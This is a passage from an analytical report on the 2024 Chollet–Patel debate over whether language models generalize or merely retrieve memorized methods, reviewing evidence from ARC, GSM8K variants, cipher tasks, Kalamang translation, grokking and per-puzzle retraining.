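Chollet could fairly answer that the networks had practised these same patterns and needed many examples. Li and Webb also checked how often swapping a network's internal representation of a token's role would flip its answer. The swap almost never worked in networks trained on 200 different examples, and it worked every time only in those trained on 100,000 or more. On Chollet's scale, handling new cases of a practised pattern is still local generalization. But he had no proof that a curve can never do more. In the interview, he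 said only that gradient descent needs data packed densely around whatever the model will face.

### The argument from ARC

Chollet relied more on ARC. More than once, when Patel described something impressive models could do, Chollet answered that a model with such abilities would be solving ARC's puzzles.

1. Each ARC puzzle has a short, simple solution program and needs only core knowledge.
2. So a system that could build even simple new programs would do well on ARC.
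3. Language models have the knowledge and can read the grids, yet they do badly.
4. So they can't build new programs, and their successes elsewhere come from retrieval.

This covers only the models that existed in June 2024. Chollet also needed the claim about curves to conclude that bigger models would fail too.

Patel conceded that it was "a fair point". But a program can be simple and still be hard to find. Chollet told him that people who use discrete program search on ARC tend to work with 100 to 200 basic operations. With 150 operations, there are 22,500 ways to chain two together and about 76 billion ways to chain five. A system might build new two-step programs and still fail almost every puzzle that needs five steps. It would then score low because it builds programs badly, even though it does more than retrieve them. People face the same rapid growth in combinations and still solve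 most of the puzzles, so the failure does reveal a large gap between the system and people.

The conclusion about retrieval has weaker support. When Patel said that Google's Gemini 1.5 could translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers after reading a grammar book in its prompt, Chollet assumed that it had found a suitable template in its enormous training data, but he cited nothing about that data. In *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, JWS (2024) sided with Chollet on most points but wasn't sure who did better in this exchange, and found it very odd that a model could manage the translation but not the puzzles.

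JWS also noticed that the two sides started from different expectations. Patel pointed out that models had failed other benchmarks at first and then more or less solved them, and asked why ARC should be any different. Models did well on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, but terribly on ARC, which suggested to JWS that ordinary benchmarks don't measure progress towards AGI.

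A commenter on the analysis thought this put too much faith in one test. People had declared other benchmarks fundamentally difficult for language models, and the next generation had usually done much better on them, so ARC might look special partly because no model had beaten it yet. Another commenter accused Chollet of trying to have it both ways. Either ARC measures intelligence and the models' failure matters, they argued, or it doesn't and the failure isn't very important. But a low ARC score can be informative even if a high one might come from practice.

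### Patel's replies

Patel accepted that the models did badly on ARC. He disputed what Chollet inferred from it.

Patel first questioned whether a low score shows that an ability is missing. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test made of abstract patterns, about half of people miss some questions that others find trivial, yet nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. A model's low score might likewise mean that it has a little of the ability rather than none. Chollet objected that people can train for IQ tests, but he answered "I think so" when Patel said that language models cover the earliest part of a spectrum.

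That is hard to reconcile with his statement ten minutes earlier that GPT-4 had more skills than its predecessors but "the same degree of generalization". Perhaps he meant that generalization lies on a spectrum and that models are stuck at the local end. If so, the two men agree that the spectrum exists but disagree over whether scaling moves a model along it. Variation in how well people solve puzzles can't settle that, because it may have different causes from the differences between large and small models.

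Patel then questioned whether the limits of current models would apply to future, larger ones. By his count, models had fewer than a trillion parameters and a brain has 10 to 30 trillion synapses, so the models were at least ten times too small. Apes also have neurons, he said, but are less intelligent because their brains are smaller. Chollet answered that differences in intelligence between people are mostly genetic, and that no amount of training data would turn someone who is not very intelligent into Einstein. He took this to suggest that models need a better architecture. His answer addresses a claim about data rather than Patel's claim about parameters. Patel agreed that cleverer people probably start with better wiring, and added that brain size also correlates with intelligence.

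The trouble with his reply is that Jack Cole's far smaller model was beating the big ones at ARC. Cole's model had practiced on similar puzzles and had its weights adjusted, so the comparison wasn't like for like, but it suggests that parameters weren't the main thing GPT-4o lacked. It is also unknown how many parameters are equivalent to one synapse.

Patel had a stronger point when he asked why bigger models need fewer examples to learn something. Chollet said that bigger models have more reusable building blocks, and that the trend continues with size as long as the new material matches what the model has already learned well enough. He said the model fails when it is given something truly novel, such as an ARC puzzle.

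This is a large concession, because by Chollet's own definition a model that learns from fewer examples looks more intelligent, at least over the range where the trend holds. Yet he had told Patel that scaling doesn't increase a model's intelligence "one bit". His formula could partly reconcile the two claims, because it divides by what the system already knew. If a bigger model learns a skill from half as many examples only because it started with much more of the solution, its score may not rise. But nobody can compute these quantities for a real model, so Chollet had no way to show that the extra prior knowledge offsets the gain from needing fewer examples.

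Finally, Patel suggested that the models might already be doing program synthesis internally. The early layers would turn tokens into more abstract concepts, the middle layers would search for programs and combine them, and the last layers would output the reasoning. Chollet replied, "Possibly. Why not?" and returned to discussing ARC.

#### Whether a frozen model can build anything

An obvious objection to Patel's suggestion is that the weights don't change while a model answers. JWS doubted for this reason that in-context learning counts as learning, since the model starts each new session without anything it picked up in the last one. A commenter replied that the activations, the numbers a model computes as it works through a prompt, do change. The commenter suggested that human learning over less than a minute may also consist of temporary neural activity. Another commenter compared the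 model to a person who learns a six-digit confirmation code, types it in and forgets it.

The commenters have the stronger argument. Frozen weights rule out lasting learning, but a model can still assemble something temporary while it runs, just as a computer can run a new program without rewiring its processor.

Less than a year after the interview, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found something that resembles Patel's sketch. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* studied Llama3-70B, an openly downloadable model from Meta. The researchers gave the model two complete triples that followed an ABA or ABB pattern and asked it to finish a third. They chose the tokens at random so that word associations couldn't help. The model got 95% right.

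To find which components contributed to the answer, the researchers ran the model on pairs of prompts that used the same tokens but followed different patterns. They copied one component's activity from one run into the other and checked whether the answer shifted toward the other pattern. They found that components in early layers mark each token by its role, A or B, regardless of which token it is. Components in intermediate layers predict which role comes next, and components in later layers look up the token with that role in the unfinished triple.

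So the model solves this task by using roles that any token can fill and inferring the pattern from two examples, rather than by recalling familiar strings of tokens. This gives Patel some support, but Chollet's view can also explain it. The machinery for handling roles formed during training, and the examples in the prompt may only select which of two familiar patterns to continue. The model would then be filling new values into a very abstract template. A typical ARC puzzle requires much more than an ABA pattern. Yang and colleagues showed that the stored methods can be general, but they didn't show that the model can combine several of them into a method it has never used.

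### Three meanings of "memorization"

Patel was most annoyed by the use of the word "memorize." He said that when a child learns algebra and can then solve any algebra problem, nobody says the child has memorized algebra, and he asked why anyone would say it of a model. Chollet replied that he would say it of the child too. In his view, people who learn to add have memorized an algorithm they can reapply, and most of what they learn in school is memorization.

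A person might solve a multiplication problem in one of three ways. Many adults recall that 12 × 12 is 144. For 347 × 86, they use long multiplication, a method they know, on numbers they may never have multiplied before. Few people know a method for multiplying two Roman numerals without converting them, but many could put one together from what they know about repeated addition and grouping.

In ordinary speech, recalling that 12 × 12 is 144 counts as memorization, but working it out by long multiplication doesn't. Chollet calls both memorization, because long multiplication applies a method already learned. He uses "program synthesis" for working out a new method, such as a way to multiply Roman numerals. He and Patel both thought that models reuse methods as well as recall answers, so that part of their disagreement was about terminology. Their substantive disagreement was about whether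 models can combine known methods into new ones, and whether they improve at this as they get larger.

Chollet saw a continuum between retrieving programs and generalizing. He said that Cole's model did recombine its building blocks when it adjusted its weights to a puzzle, but only in a very shallow way, whereas discrete program search combines a few basic operations into long programs. He wanted something between the two. Patel brought up an idea from Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, that intelligence is a hierarchy of associated memories. On this view, Sherlock Holmes needs only a few clues because he has learned higher-level associations. Patel added that a brain is just connected synapses, so it too must simply be activating the right circuit. "You are, yeah," said Chollet. "It's a matter of degree." He thought a system becomes really general when it has a memory and can also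 search to some depth.

Chollet conceded that people never do pure recall or pure reasoning. Even a mathematician proving a theorem, he said, relies on the shape of proofs she has seen before. He also agreed that interpolation can be creative. But if people and models both mix recall with recombination, Chollet has to show that models recombine very little to refute Patel, not just point out that they recall a lot.

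JWS thought that this part of the interview contained the crux of the debate, and that the two men kept misunderstanding each other because Patel judged intelligence by outputs and Chollet by the process behind them. Patel suspected that Chollet had defined models as incapable of generalizing. JWS thought Chollet's deeper claim was that the world changes too much for any stock of methods to be enough. JWS wrote that without this belief, Chollet would be much closer to the scaling view.

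JWS thought Chollet won the exchange because Patel kept repeating that enough interpolation amounts to intelligence, which is the point in dispute. That criticism is fair, but Chollet did something similar. When Patel complained that Chollet labelled every success with novelty "interpolation", Chollet replied that interpolation can't be enough for all kinds of novelty because "then LLMs would be AGI". That follows only if interpolation can do no more than current models do, which Patel had been denying for half an hour.

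### What each side predicts

eggsyntax (2024), in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a post on the forum LessWrong two weeks after the interview, divided the problem up usefully. One can ask whether language models' weakness at general reasoning is real or an illusion. If it is real, one can ask whether scale will fix it or whether it is fundamental. Patel largely accepted that the models of the day had a real weakness, so he and Chollet were mostly arguing about whether it would last.

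Their positions lead to different expectations in some tests and the same ones in others.

| Test | If models mostly retrieve | If models generalize more as they grow |
|---|---|---|
| A common type of problem with new numbers | They succeed | They succeed |
| A rare variant that is no harder than the common one | They often fail | Small models fail, bigger ones cope |
| Simple puzzles unlike anything in the training data | Scores stay low in bigger models trained the same way | Scores climb with size |
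| A look inside a model at work on such a puzzle | One stored method runs on new values | Parts of several methods combine in a new way |

A high score on ordinary maths problems therefore doesn't show whether a model is retrieving stored programs or generalizing, so Patel and Chollet could both take the same 95% as support for their views. Both expected models to improve once they could do more work on each puzzle. Chollet thought adding this ability was the hard part of building intelligence, while Patel's friends thought it would be fairly easy.

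Either side could also protect its view from almost any result. If a model solves something new, Chollet can say that a similar method must have been in its training data. He did something like this in an August 2024 talk, according to the summary *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, when he attributed apparent progress in some of the models' weak areas to "superficial, brittle fixes". If a model fails, Patel can say that the next one will be bigger. To get past this, someone has to define what counts as new before the test, and then either check the training data or change a familiar task so that it is rarer but no harder.

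## Four examples the debaters argued over

Besides ARC, Chollet and Patel argued over school arithmetic, a simple cipher, a language with very few speakers, and a small network that learns to add. They mostly agreed on what the models could do in each case but disagreed about how the models did it. Researchers have run experiments on all four, some before the interview and some well after it.

### School arithmetic

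GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. They require only basic arithmetic, usually in several steps. Patel read out one about a class of 30 students in which a fifth are 12 years old, a third are 13 and a tenth are 11. The task is to find how many are some other age. The three groups have 6, 10 and 3 students, or 19 in total, which leaves 11. Chollet called GSM8K "a memorization benchmark" because he thought stored templates were enough to solve it.

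A model might also simply recall the answers, which have been online for years. To check this, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote in the style of GSM8K for the data company Scale AI. The writers saw three GSM8K problems as examples and could not use a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers threw out any problem where the two answers differed. The researchers also matched GSM8K in the size of the answers and, roughly, the number of steps.

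The problems in GSM8K and the newer GSM1k look very similar. The researchers showed 19 people groups of five problems, four old and one new, and paid them for spotting the new one. They succeeded 21.83% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Another 14 people solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones in 15 minutes. A model that does much worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K therefore probably had an unfair advantage on GSM8K.

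| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% |

Some of the smaller models had probably memorized part of the test. Zhang and colleagues measured how likely each model was to generate the exact text of the GSM8K questions. Models that were more likely to do so tended to have larger score drops on the new set, but the relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.36. The Llemma models were among the exceptions, since their scores hardly dropped even though their published training data contained a few GSM8K questions.

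The strongest models did about equally well on both sets. Either their developers had been more careful to keep the test out of the training data, or the models could do the arithmetic well enough that having seen the test made no difference. Zhang and colleagues leaned towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of overfitting to GSM8K, and they thought it unlikely that the company had cleaned the data for just one model. Even Phi-2, which scored six points lower on the new problems, solved half of them.

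So GPT-4o wasn't reciting answers, which is compatible with Chollet's account of stored methods. But the problems combine operations in many orders, so a model that gets 93% of them right must have either a great many templates or some ability to assemble a solution from smaller pieces. Chollet didn't say how many templates he thought GSM8K required, which makes his explanation difficult to test.

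#### Changing the numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, October 2024) describes a test built from explicit templates. The researchers, most of them at Apple, replaced the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K questions with blanks, then filled in the blanks 50 different ways to make 5,000 questions that needed the same reasoning as the originals. On Chollet's account, a model with the right template should still answer correctly. If it fails, its abilities are even narrower than he described.

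Most of the 25 models scored lower on the new versions. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88.0% to 82.1% and Google's Gemma2-9B from 87.0% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o fell only from 95.0% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate steps from their training data.

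These drops are limited evidence for that conclusion. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* points out that a model can reason correctly and still get a sum wrong, and that some of the new questions have harder sums. In one GSM8K question, a child receives 62 toys, but the template for that question uses numbers between 100 and 500, so it can't reproduce the original. The post estimates that the larger numbers would reduce Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting all three of the question's sums right from 86.6% to 82.1%. That would be most of the drop that Mirzadeh and colleagues found for that model, though the estimate covers only one template.

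A hundred questions is also a small sample. A model that gets 88 of them right could easily have a true success rate from about 80% to 93%, so a score of 82% on a larger set doesn't show much. After allowing for this, the critique finds that three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new questions and one did significantly better. It also finds weak evidence of a general decline across the models as a group. Mirzadeh and colleagues had used a test that treats the score on the original 100 questions as exact. They later conceded that their results would not be significant under their critics' assumptions, but they didn't think extensive statistical testing added much to their main point.

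Two of the four significant results look doubtful. Mirzadeh and colleagues report that Llama3-8B and its instruction-tuned version both scored 74.6% on the new questions, with identical margins of error, although they scored 61% and 74% on the originals. They also report the same score, 25.6%, for both versions of Gemma-7B. If someone copied these figures into the wrong rows, the base Llama model may not have improved from 61%, and the base Gemma model may not have fallen from 50%.

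Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, settled part of this by rerunning 20 of the models. They grouped each original question with its 50 variants to account for some questions being harder than others. Eight models' scores changed significantly. These included the instruction-tuned Gemma-7B but not the base version, as one would expect if the earlier figure was a mistake. They also confirmed that the new questions contain larger numbers. Once they accounted for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which they could think of no explanation besides copying learned patterns.

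Długosz and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier, so their results are little evidence about the best current systems. But the results leave only weak support for the claim that changing the numbers in a problem is enough to make language models fail, and GPT-4o's performance never dropped much to begin with.

#### Adding steps

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made the questions longer, which tests whether models can combine more steps. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. In a longer version, the price falls again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which brings the total to $24. An even longer version adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, so the caller pays $18.

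| Model | Usual length | One clause added | Two clauses added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, instruction-tuned | 40.1% | 19.5% | 4.5% |
| Gemma2-9B, instruction-tuned | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% |
| Gemma2-27B, instruction-tuned | 88.3% | 80.7% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues thought the declines fitted their view that models match patterns. But each extra step gives a model, like a person, another chance to make a mistake. The differences between models also look more like what Patel expected. With two added clauses, the smallest Gemma2 model keeps about a ninth of its usual score, and the largest keeps more than two thirds. Bigger models may also make fewer arithmetic mistakes, and nobody separated that effect from a better ability to combine steps.

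One experiment favours Chollet. Researchers fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with one added clause. The model became slightly better at other questions of that length but worse at questions with two added clauses, so practising one kind of problem had not taught it to go a step further.

#### Irrelevant details

Accuracy dropped most when Mirzadeh and colleagues added a detail that should not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but Llama3-8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

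On questions like this, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%, and Phi-3-mini's from 80.7% to 18.0%. ICLR Blogposts confirms that the drop is significant for every model. Adding eight solved versions of the same question to the prompt, all without the irrelevant detail, didn't help most of the models tested.

This looks like a model retrieving the wrong template. In school problems, a number that describes part of a group usually has to be used in the calculation, and the models may have learned to subtract it.

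But people might also wonder whether the detail matters, since the question must mention it for some reason. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on LessWrong, reports a new version of the test with GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions, so Opus 4.6 wrote details meant to be irrelevant for 945 questions, and GPT-5.5 then judged whether each one was. On the full set, the scores fell about as much as they had in 2024. On the 117 questions whose details GPT-5.5 judged irrelevant, they fell by at most two percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no drop. This was true even of GPT-4o, which Apple had tested in 2024.

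The post concludes that the models had sensibly treated ambiguous details as relevant. That may explain many of the errors, but the filter could have made the models look better than they are. If GPT-5.5 can tell that a detail is irrelevant, other language models probably can too, so the filter may have removed the most misleading details along with the ambiguous ones. o1-mini's mistake is also hard to defend as a reasonable interpretation, because smaller kiwis still count as kiwis.

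### The Caesar cipher

A Caesar cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, returning to A after Z. Chollet said models could do this for shifts of three or five, which are common in online examples, but would fail for an arbitrary number such as nine.

```
Message         M   E   E   T      A   T      N   O   O   N
Position       13   5   5  20      1  20     14  15  15  14
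Add nine       22  14  14  29     10  29     23  24  24  23
Wrap past 26   22  14  14   3     10   3     23  24  24  23
Cipher          V   N   N   C      J   C      W   X   X   W
```

Decoding the message means subtracting nine from each letter's position in the alphabet, and adding 26 if the result is less than one. A shift of three works the same way. Chollet argued that a model that had learned the general method would decode every shift equally well, so a model that can decode only the common ones must have memorized them separately. Patel answered that the same was true of humans, but he didn't elaborate.

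Chollet gave no source, but McCoy, Yao and colleagues at Princeton had published similar results nine months earlier in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text should do better on tasks and answers that are common there, even when their frequency ought to make no difference. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including shift ciphers. A shift of 13 is more than a hundred times as common online as a shift of 12, partly because people have long used it to hide spoilers on internet forums.

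In one example, GPT-4 had to decode the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." It got every word right when the shift was 13. With a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

The same thing happened with other tasks. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. It translated sentences into the usual form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, with 42% accuracy, and into a rare form with 23%.

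This supports Chollet's claim that a model may know a common case without having the general method. Another result fits his account less well. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages in a simple cipher correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but 13% when it was an unlikely one. A stored decoding program would work equally well on both, because it only shifts letters along the alphabet.

GPT-4 was apparently mixing decoding with guesses about what someone would probably write. Its sentence about the apocalypse fits this explanation. The first four words have the right number of letters, and the first letter and the word "not" are correct. The rest is fluent English that has little to do with the cipher. McCoy and colleagues found the same tendency when they asked GPT-4 to reverse the order of words in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 53%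 when it wasn't.

#### Letting the model work through the steps

A person can decode a cipher with a shift of nine by writing out each letter, and a language model can do something similar if the prompt asks it to show its steps. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) gave GPT-4 and other models ciphers with every shift from 1 to 25 and had them write out their steps before the answer.

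This let the models solve many of the rarer shifts. But they still did unusually well at a shift of 13, and for other shifts, their accuracy tended to fall as they had to count more places. Changing only how probable the answer was could move GPT-4's accuracy from 26% to 70%. Prabhakar and colleagues concluded that the models were using both memorization and a noisy kind of genuine reasoning.

Chollet had said that a larger shift doesn't make the problem more complex. That is true for a program that adds a number to each letter's position, but someone who counts along the alphabet has more chances to lose their place with a shift of nine than with a shift of three. A lower score at nine can therefore come from either an unreliable general method or memorized cases. The unusually good score at 13 is better evidence of memorization, because an unreliable counter would make more mistakes at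 13 than at nine.

McCoy and his colleagues ran their earlier experiments again on o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024). o1-preview did much better than the earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

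Chollet was right about a weakness of the models he knew, but wrong if he meant that language models can only ever memorize particular shifts. With the extra steps, models could use the general method, though not reliably. It is less clear how far this counts as a new ability, since explanations of Caesar ciphers are common online and a model could have learned the method from them.

### The Kalamang grammar book

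Gemini 1.5 translated Kalamang, a language from western New Guinea, with a grammar book in its prompt. Patel said the model was "basically" able to speak it, and added that he couldn't learn to form Spanish sentences from a dictionary. Chollet attributed the model's success to a template in the training data.

Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) introduced the test in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*. They chose Kalamang because it has almost no presence online. They gave models a linguist's grammar of several hundred pages, a word list and a few hundred Kalamang sentences with English translations, then had them translate new sentences in both directions.

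Tanzer and colleagues scored each translation with chrF, which measures how many short sequences of characters the translation shares with a reference translation. One of the researchers also learned Kalamang from the same materials for comparison.

| Translator | Kalamang to English | English to Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model in 2023 | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| Person who studied the same materials | 51.6 | 57.0 |

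The 2023 models could read only part of the book at a time. Gemini 1.5 could read all of it at once, and Google reported that it translated from English into Kalamang about as well as the person who had learned from the same material. This is impressive, but "speak" overstates it because the test consists of separate written sentences. The comparison with Patel's Spanish isn't quite fair either, because a dictionary doesn't show how to put words together, whereas the model had a grammar and hundreds of translated examples.

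Patel's argument implied that Gemini had learned from the book's explanations of grammar. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* They gave models either the book's translated examples or its explanations of grammar, and almost all the improvement came from the examples. They also got comparable results by fine-tuning an ordinary translation model, a much less general system, on the translated examples.

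Aycock and colleagues found that grammatical information could help with other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. But for translation, the models relied mainly on matching new sentences to ones already translated, so they worked far less like a linguist applying rules than Patel's description suggests.

Chollet's explanation is also weak. Gemini could not have found Kalamang's vocabulary in a template from another language, so it must have learned the words and some of the word order from the prompt. It could have already learned a general method for translating from examples, because its training data included a vast amount of translated text. Using that method would be local generalization on Chollet's scale. It is also a useful kind of learning, and the person in the experiment presumably relied on knowledge of other languages too.

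### Grokking

Patel's last example was grokking, in which a neural network first memorizes its training data and learns the underlying rule much later. He mentioned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Nine o'clock plus seven hours is four o'clock, because the count starts again at 1 after 12.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described the effect in *Grokking*. They trained small networks on tables of arithmetic like this, with some of the entries held back. They gave one network half of the table for division on a clock with 97 numbers. Within a thousand training steps, it got nearly all of the training examples right but did badly on the entries it had not seen. They kept training it past the point where most researchers would have stopped and concluded that it had memorized the table, and after nearly a million steps it got the unseen entries right as well.

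In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a small transformer, the type of network that underlies language models, to add on a clock with 113 numbers. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The trained network turned each number into an angle and added the angles, like turning a clock hand once for each number.

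The network represents a number *a* by the sine and cosine of an angle *wa*, where *w* is a whole-number multiple of 360°/113. It can then combine two numbers using a rule from school trigonometry.

```
cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)
```

The network gives each possible answer *c* a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is highest when *c* is the correct answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. With only one value of *w*, some wrong answers would score almost as high, so it adds the scores from several values.

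Nanda and colleagues found that the network changed gradually inside, even though its score on unseen pairs rose suddenly. After memorizing the training examples, the network slowly developed the mechanism for adding angles while still relying mostly on the memorized answers. It then removed those answers, and the score on unseen pairs rose sharply. Training included weight decay, a penalty for large weights, which favoured the general method because it needed less total weight than thousands of separate answers.

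Chollet replied to Patel that grokking was an instance of the minimum description length principle, under which the shortest program that fits the data tends to generalize best. A network can start with a table of answers and keep compressing it until only a rule is left. Chollet called this "memorization plus regularization", where regularization means pressure towards simpler solutions. Patel asked whether that was another name for generalization, and Chollet agreed that it "absolutely leads to generalization".

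The network learned a method that nobody had given it, which shows that training by gradient descent can produce more than a lookup table. But it needed thousands of examples and a long training run to learn one operation for one size of clock, while ARC gives a solver about three examples. By Chollet's definition, the network acquired its skill very inefficiently. It also learned by changing its weights, which a language model doesn't do when it answers a prompt.

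Patel took grokking as support for his view that compression would lead bigger models to go from learning single skills to learning what many skills have in common. Grokking makes this plausible, but neither experiment tested it, since each network learned only one operation at a time.

### Tracing answers back to their sources

In all four examples, Chollet and Patel had to guess what a model had taken from its training data. For *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for direct evidence, using two language models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and access to the pre-training data.

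The researchers used influence functions to estimate how much each document affected the probability of a given answer, since retraining the model without each document in turn would have been far too expensive. They applied these functions to five million documents and compared the results for factual questions with those for simple maths problems, such as two-step sums, finding the slope of a line and solving an equation for *x*.

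For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. Different facts also depended on largely different documents, as one would expect if the model had stored each fact separately.

For the maths questions, by contrast, the answers usually did not appear in the most influential documents. Many of these documents instead showed how to do the calculation, in a formula, a worked example or code. A document that influenced the model's answer to one slope question also tended to influence its answers to slope questions with different numbers, so the model seemed to have learned a reusable method from such documents.

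This counts against the idea that models solve such problems by remembering the answers. It also gives Chollet some of the evidence he lacked when he told Patel that models retrieve methods from their training data. The five million documents were only a small sample of that data, so some answers may have been in documents the researchers didn't check. The questions also all called for familiar procedures, so the study didn't test what a model does when no document shows the method it needs.

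## Giving models a way to adapt to each puzzle

If language models mostly retrieve stored methods, as Chollet believed, they need another way to solve puzzles that no stored method fits. Some researchers use a computer to search for a program that solves the puzzle, some retrain the model on each puzzle, and others ask a language model to write thousands of programs and keep the ones that work. During 2024, the best score on ARC-AGI-1's private set rose from about 33% to 55.5%.

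### Fitting a curve or searching for a program

Chollet told Patel that deep learning and discrete program search have opposite strengths. Gradient descent needs many examples, but it finds a good fit quickly even with billions of weights, because a computer can calculate which way to adjust each one to reduce the error.

In discrete program search, the computer combines basic operations, such as rotating a grid or recolouring a shape, until it finds a program that turns every example input into the right output. One or two examples may be enough, because a short program seldom fits them by accident. But there are a great many programs to try, and the computer has no way to tell which change would bring a program closer to the right one, because a single wrong step can produce a grid that looks nothing like the answer.

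Chollet wanted to build a system around program search and use neural networks to guide it. One network would predict the most likely next operation, and another would evaluate the unfinished program to determine whether the search should continue or back up. He compared this to chess, where players calculate only the few moves that their intuition suggests. If a network could narrow each step to the five most likely operations, the search would have to consider only 3,125 of the 76 billion five-step programs. Networks could also supply common-sense knowledge, and some of the programs' building blocks could be small networks themselves. Chollet said that "something like this would solve ARC."

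Chollet called building such a system "the very hard and unobvious part" of the work. He and Knoop were still arguing for the hybrid that autumn in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024), where they argued that deep learning was not enough to win the prize.

### Trying every program

The simplest kind of program search uses no neural network. In an invented example, the list of operations has only three entries: mirror the grid left to right, rotate it a quarter turn clockwise, and let the coloured cells drop. The grid on the left is the input, and the one on the right is the output.

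```
Input        After dropping      After turning

0 3 0        0 0 0               2 0 0
0 0 0        0 0 0               3 0 0
2 0 0        2 3 0               0 0 0
```

The computer first tries each operation alone, and none gives the right output. It then tries all nine ordered pairs, and only "drop, then turn" works. (Turning first and dropping afterwards leaves the 2 and the 3 at opposite ends of the bottom row.) It checks that program on the remaining examples and, if the program fits them all, runs it on the test grid.

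The winner of the 2020 contest, who competed as icecuber, used a more elaborate version of this. His program applied operations to pieces of the input grid, then applied more operations to the results, until some sequence of operations produced the example output. It scored about 20%, while no deep-learning entry that year scored above 1%. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes brute-force search as the dominant style for the next three years. Agnis Liukis got the best score from a single entry of this kind, 40%, in 2024.

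Much of the knowledge in such a system is in its list of operations. If the list includes "drop", the system can solve the falling puzzle in one step. Otherwise, it has to build that operation from smaller ones and may never succeed. A person chooses the operations, usually after studying the public puzzles. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, the knowledge in the list counts as priors, so a search that relies on a well-chosen list deserves less credit than its score suggests.

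### Retraining the model on each puzzle

Jack Cole's small model held the record at the time of the interview. Cole and Osman (2025) later explained their approach in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*. They started from LongT5, a Google language model, and trained it on ordinary text, a lot of computer code and a very large number of ARC-like puzzles. Programs generated many of these puzzles by applying randomly chosen operations to grids. They trained the model to predict both the output grid and the names of the operations that produced it.

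For each new puzzle, the system then does the following.

1. It takes one of the example pairs and hides its output. The remaining pairs and the hidden one make a smaller puzzle with a known answer.
2. It makes many variants of these smaller puzzles by swapping colours, rotating and flipping the grids, and reordering the examples.
3. It trains the model briefly on the variants, which changes all of its weights.
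4. It gives the retrained model several rotated and flipped versions of the real test, turns each predicted grid back to the original orientation, and submits the most common answers.

In the falling-cells puzzle from the start of this report, rotating the grids makes the cells fall sideways. The model therefore can't solve every version by moving cells down, and has to infer the direction from the examples. Voting helps because each puzzle has one correct grid and many possible wrong ones, so wrong answers rarely agree with each other.

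Cole and Osman measured how much each part contributed on the private set, with two attempts per puzzle and two hours on one P100 graphics processor.

| Model | Neither | Voting only | Retraining and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, a tenth of the training data | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| Base, all of the training data | 5% | 13% | 39% |
| Large, a tenth of the training data | 10% | 18% | 26% |

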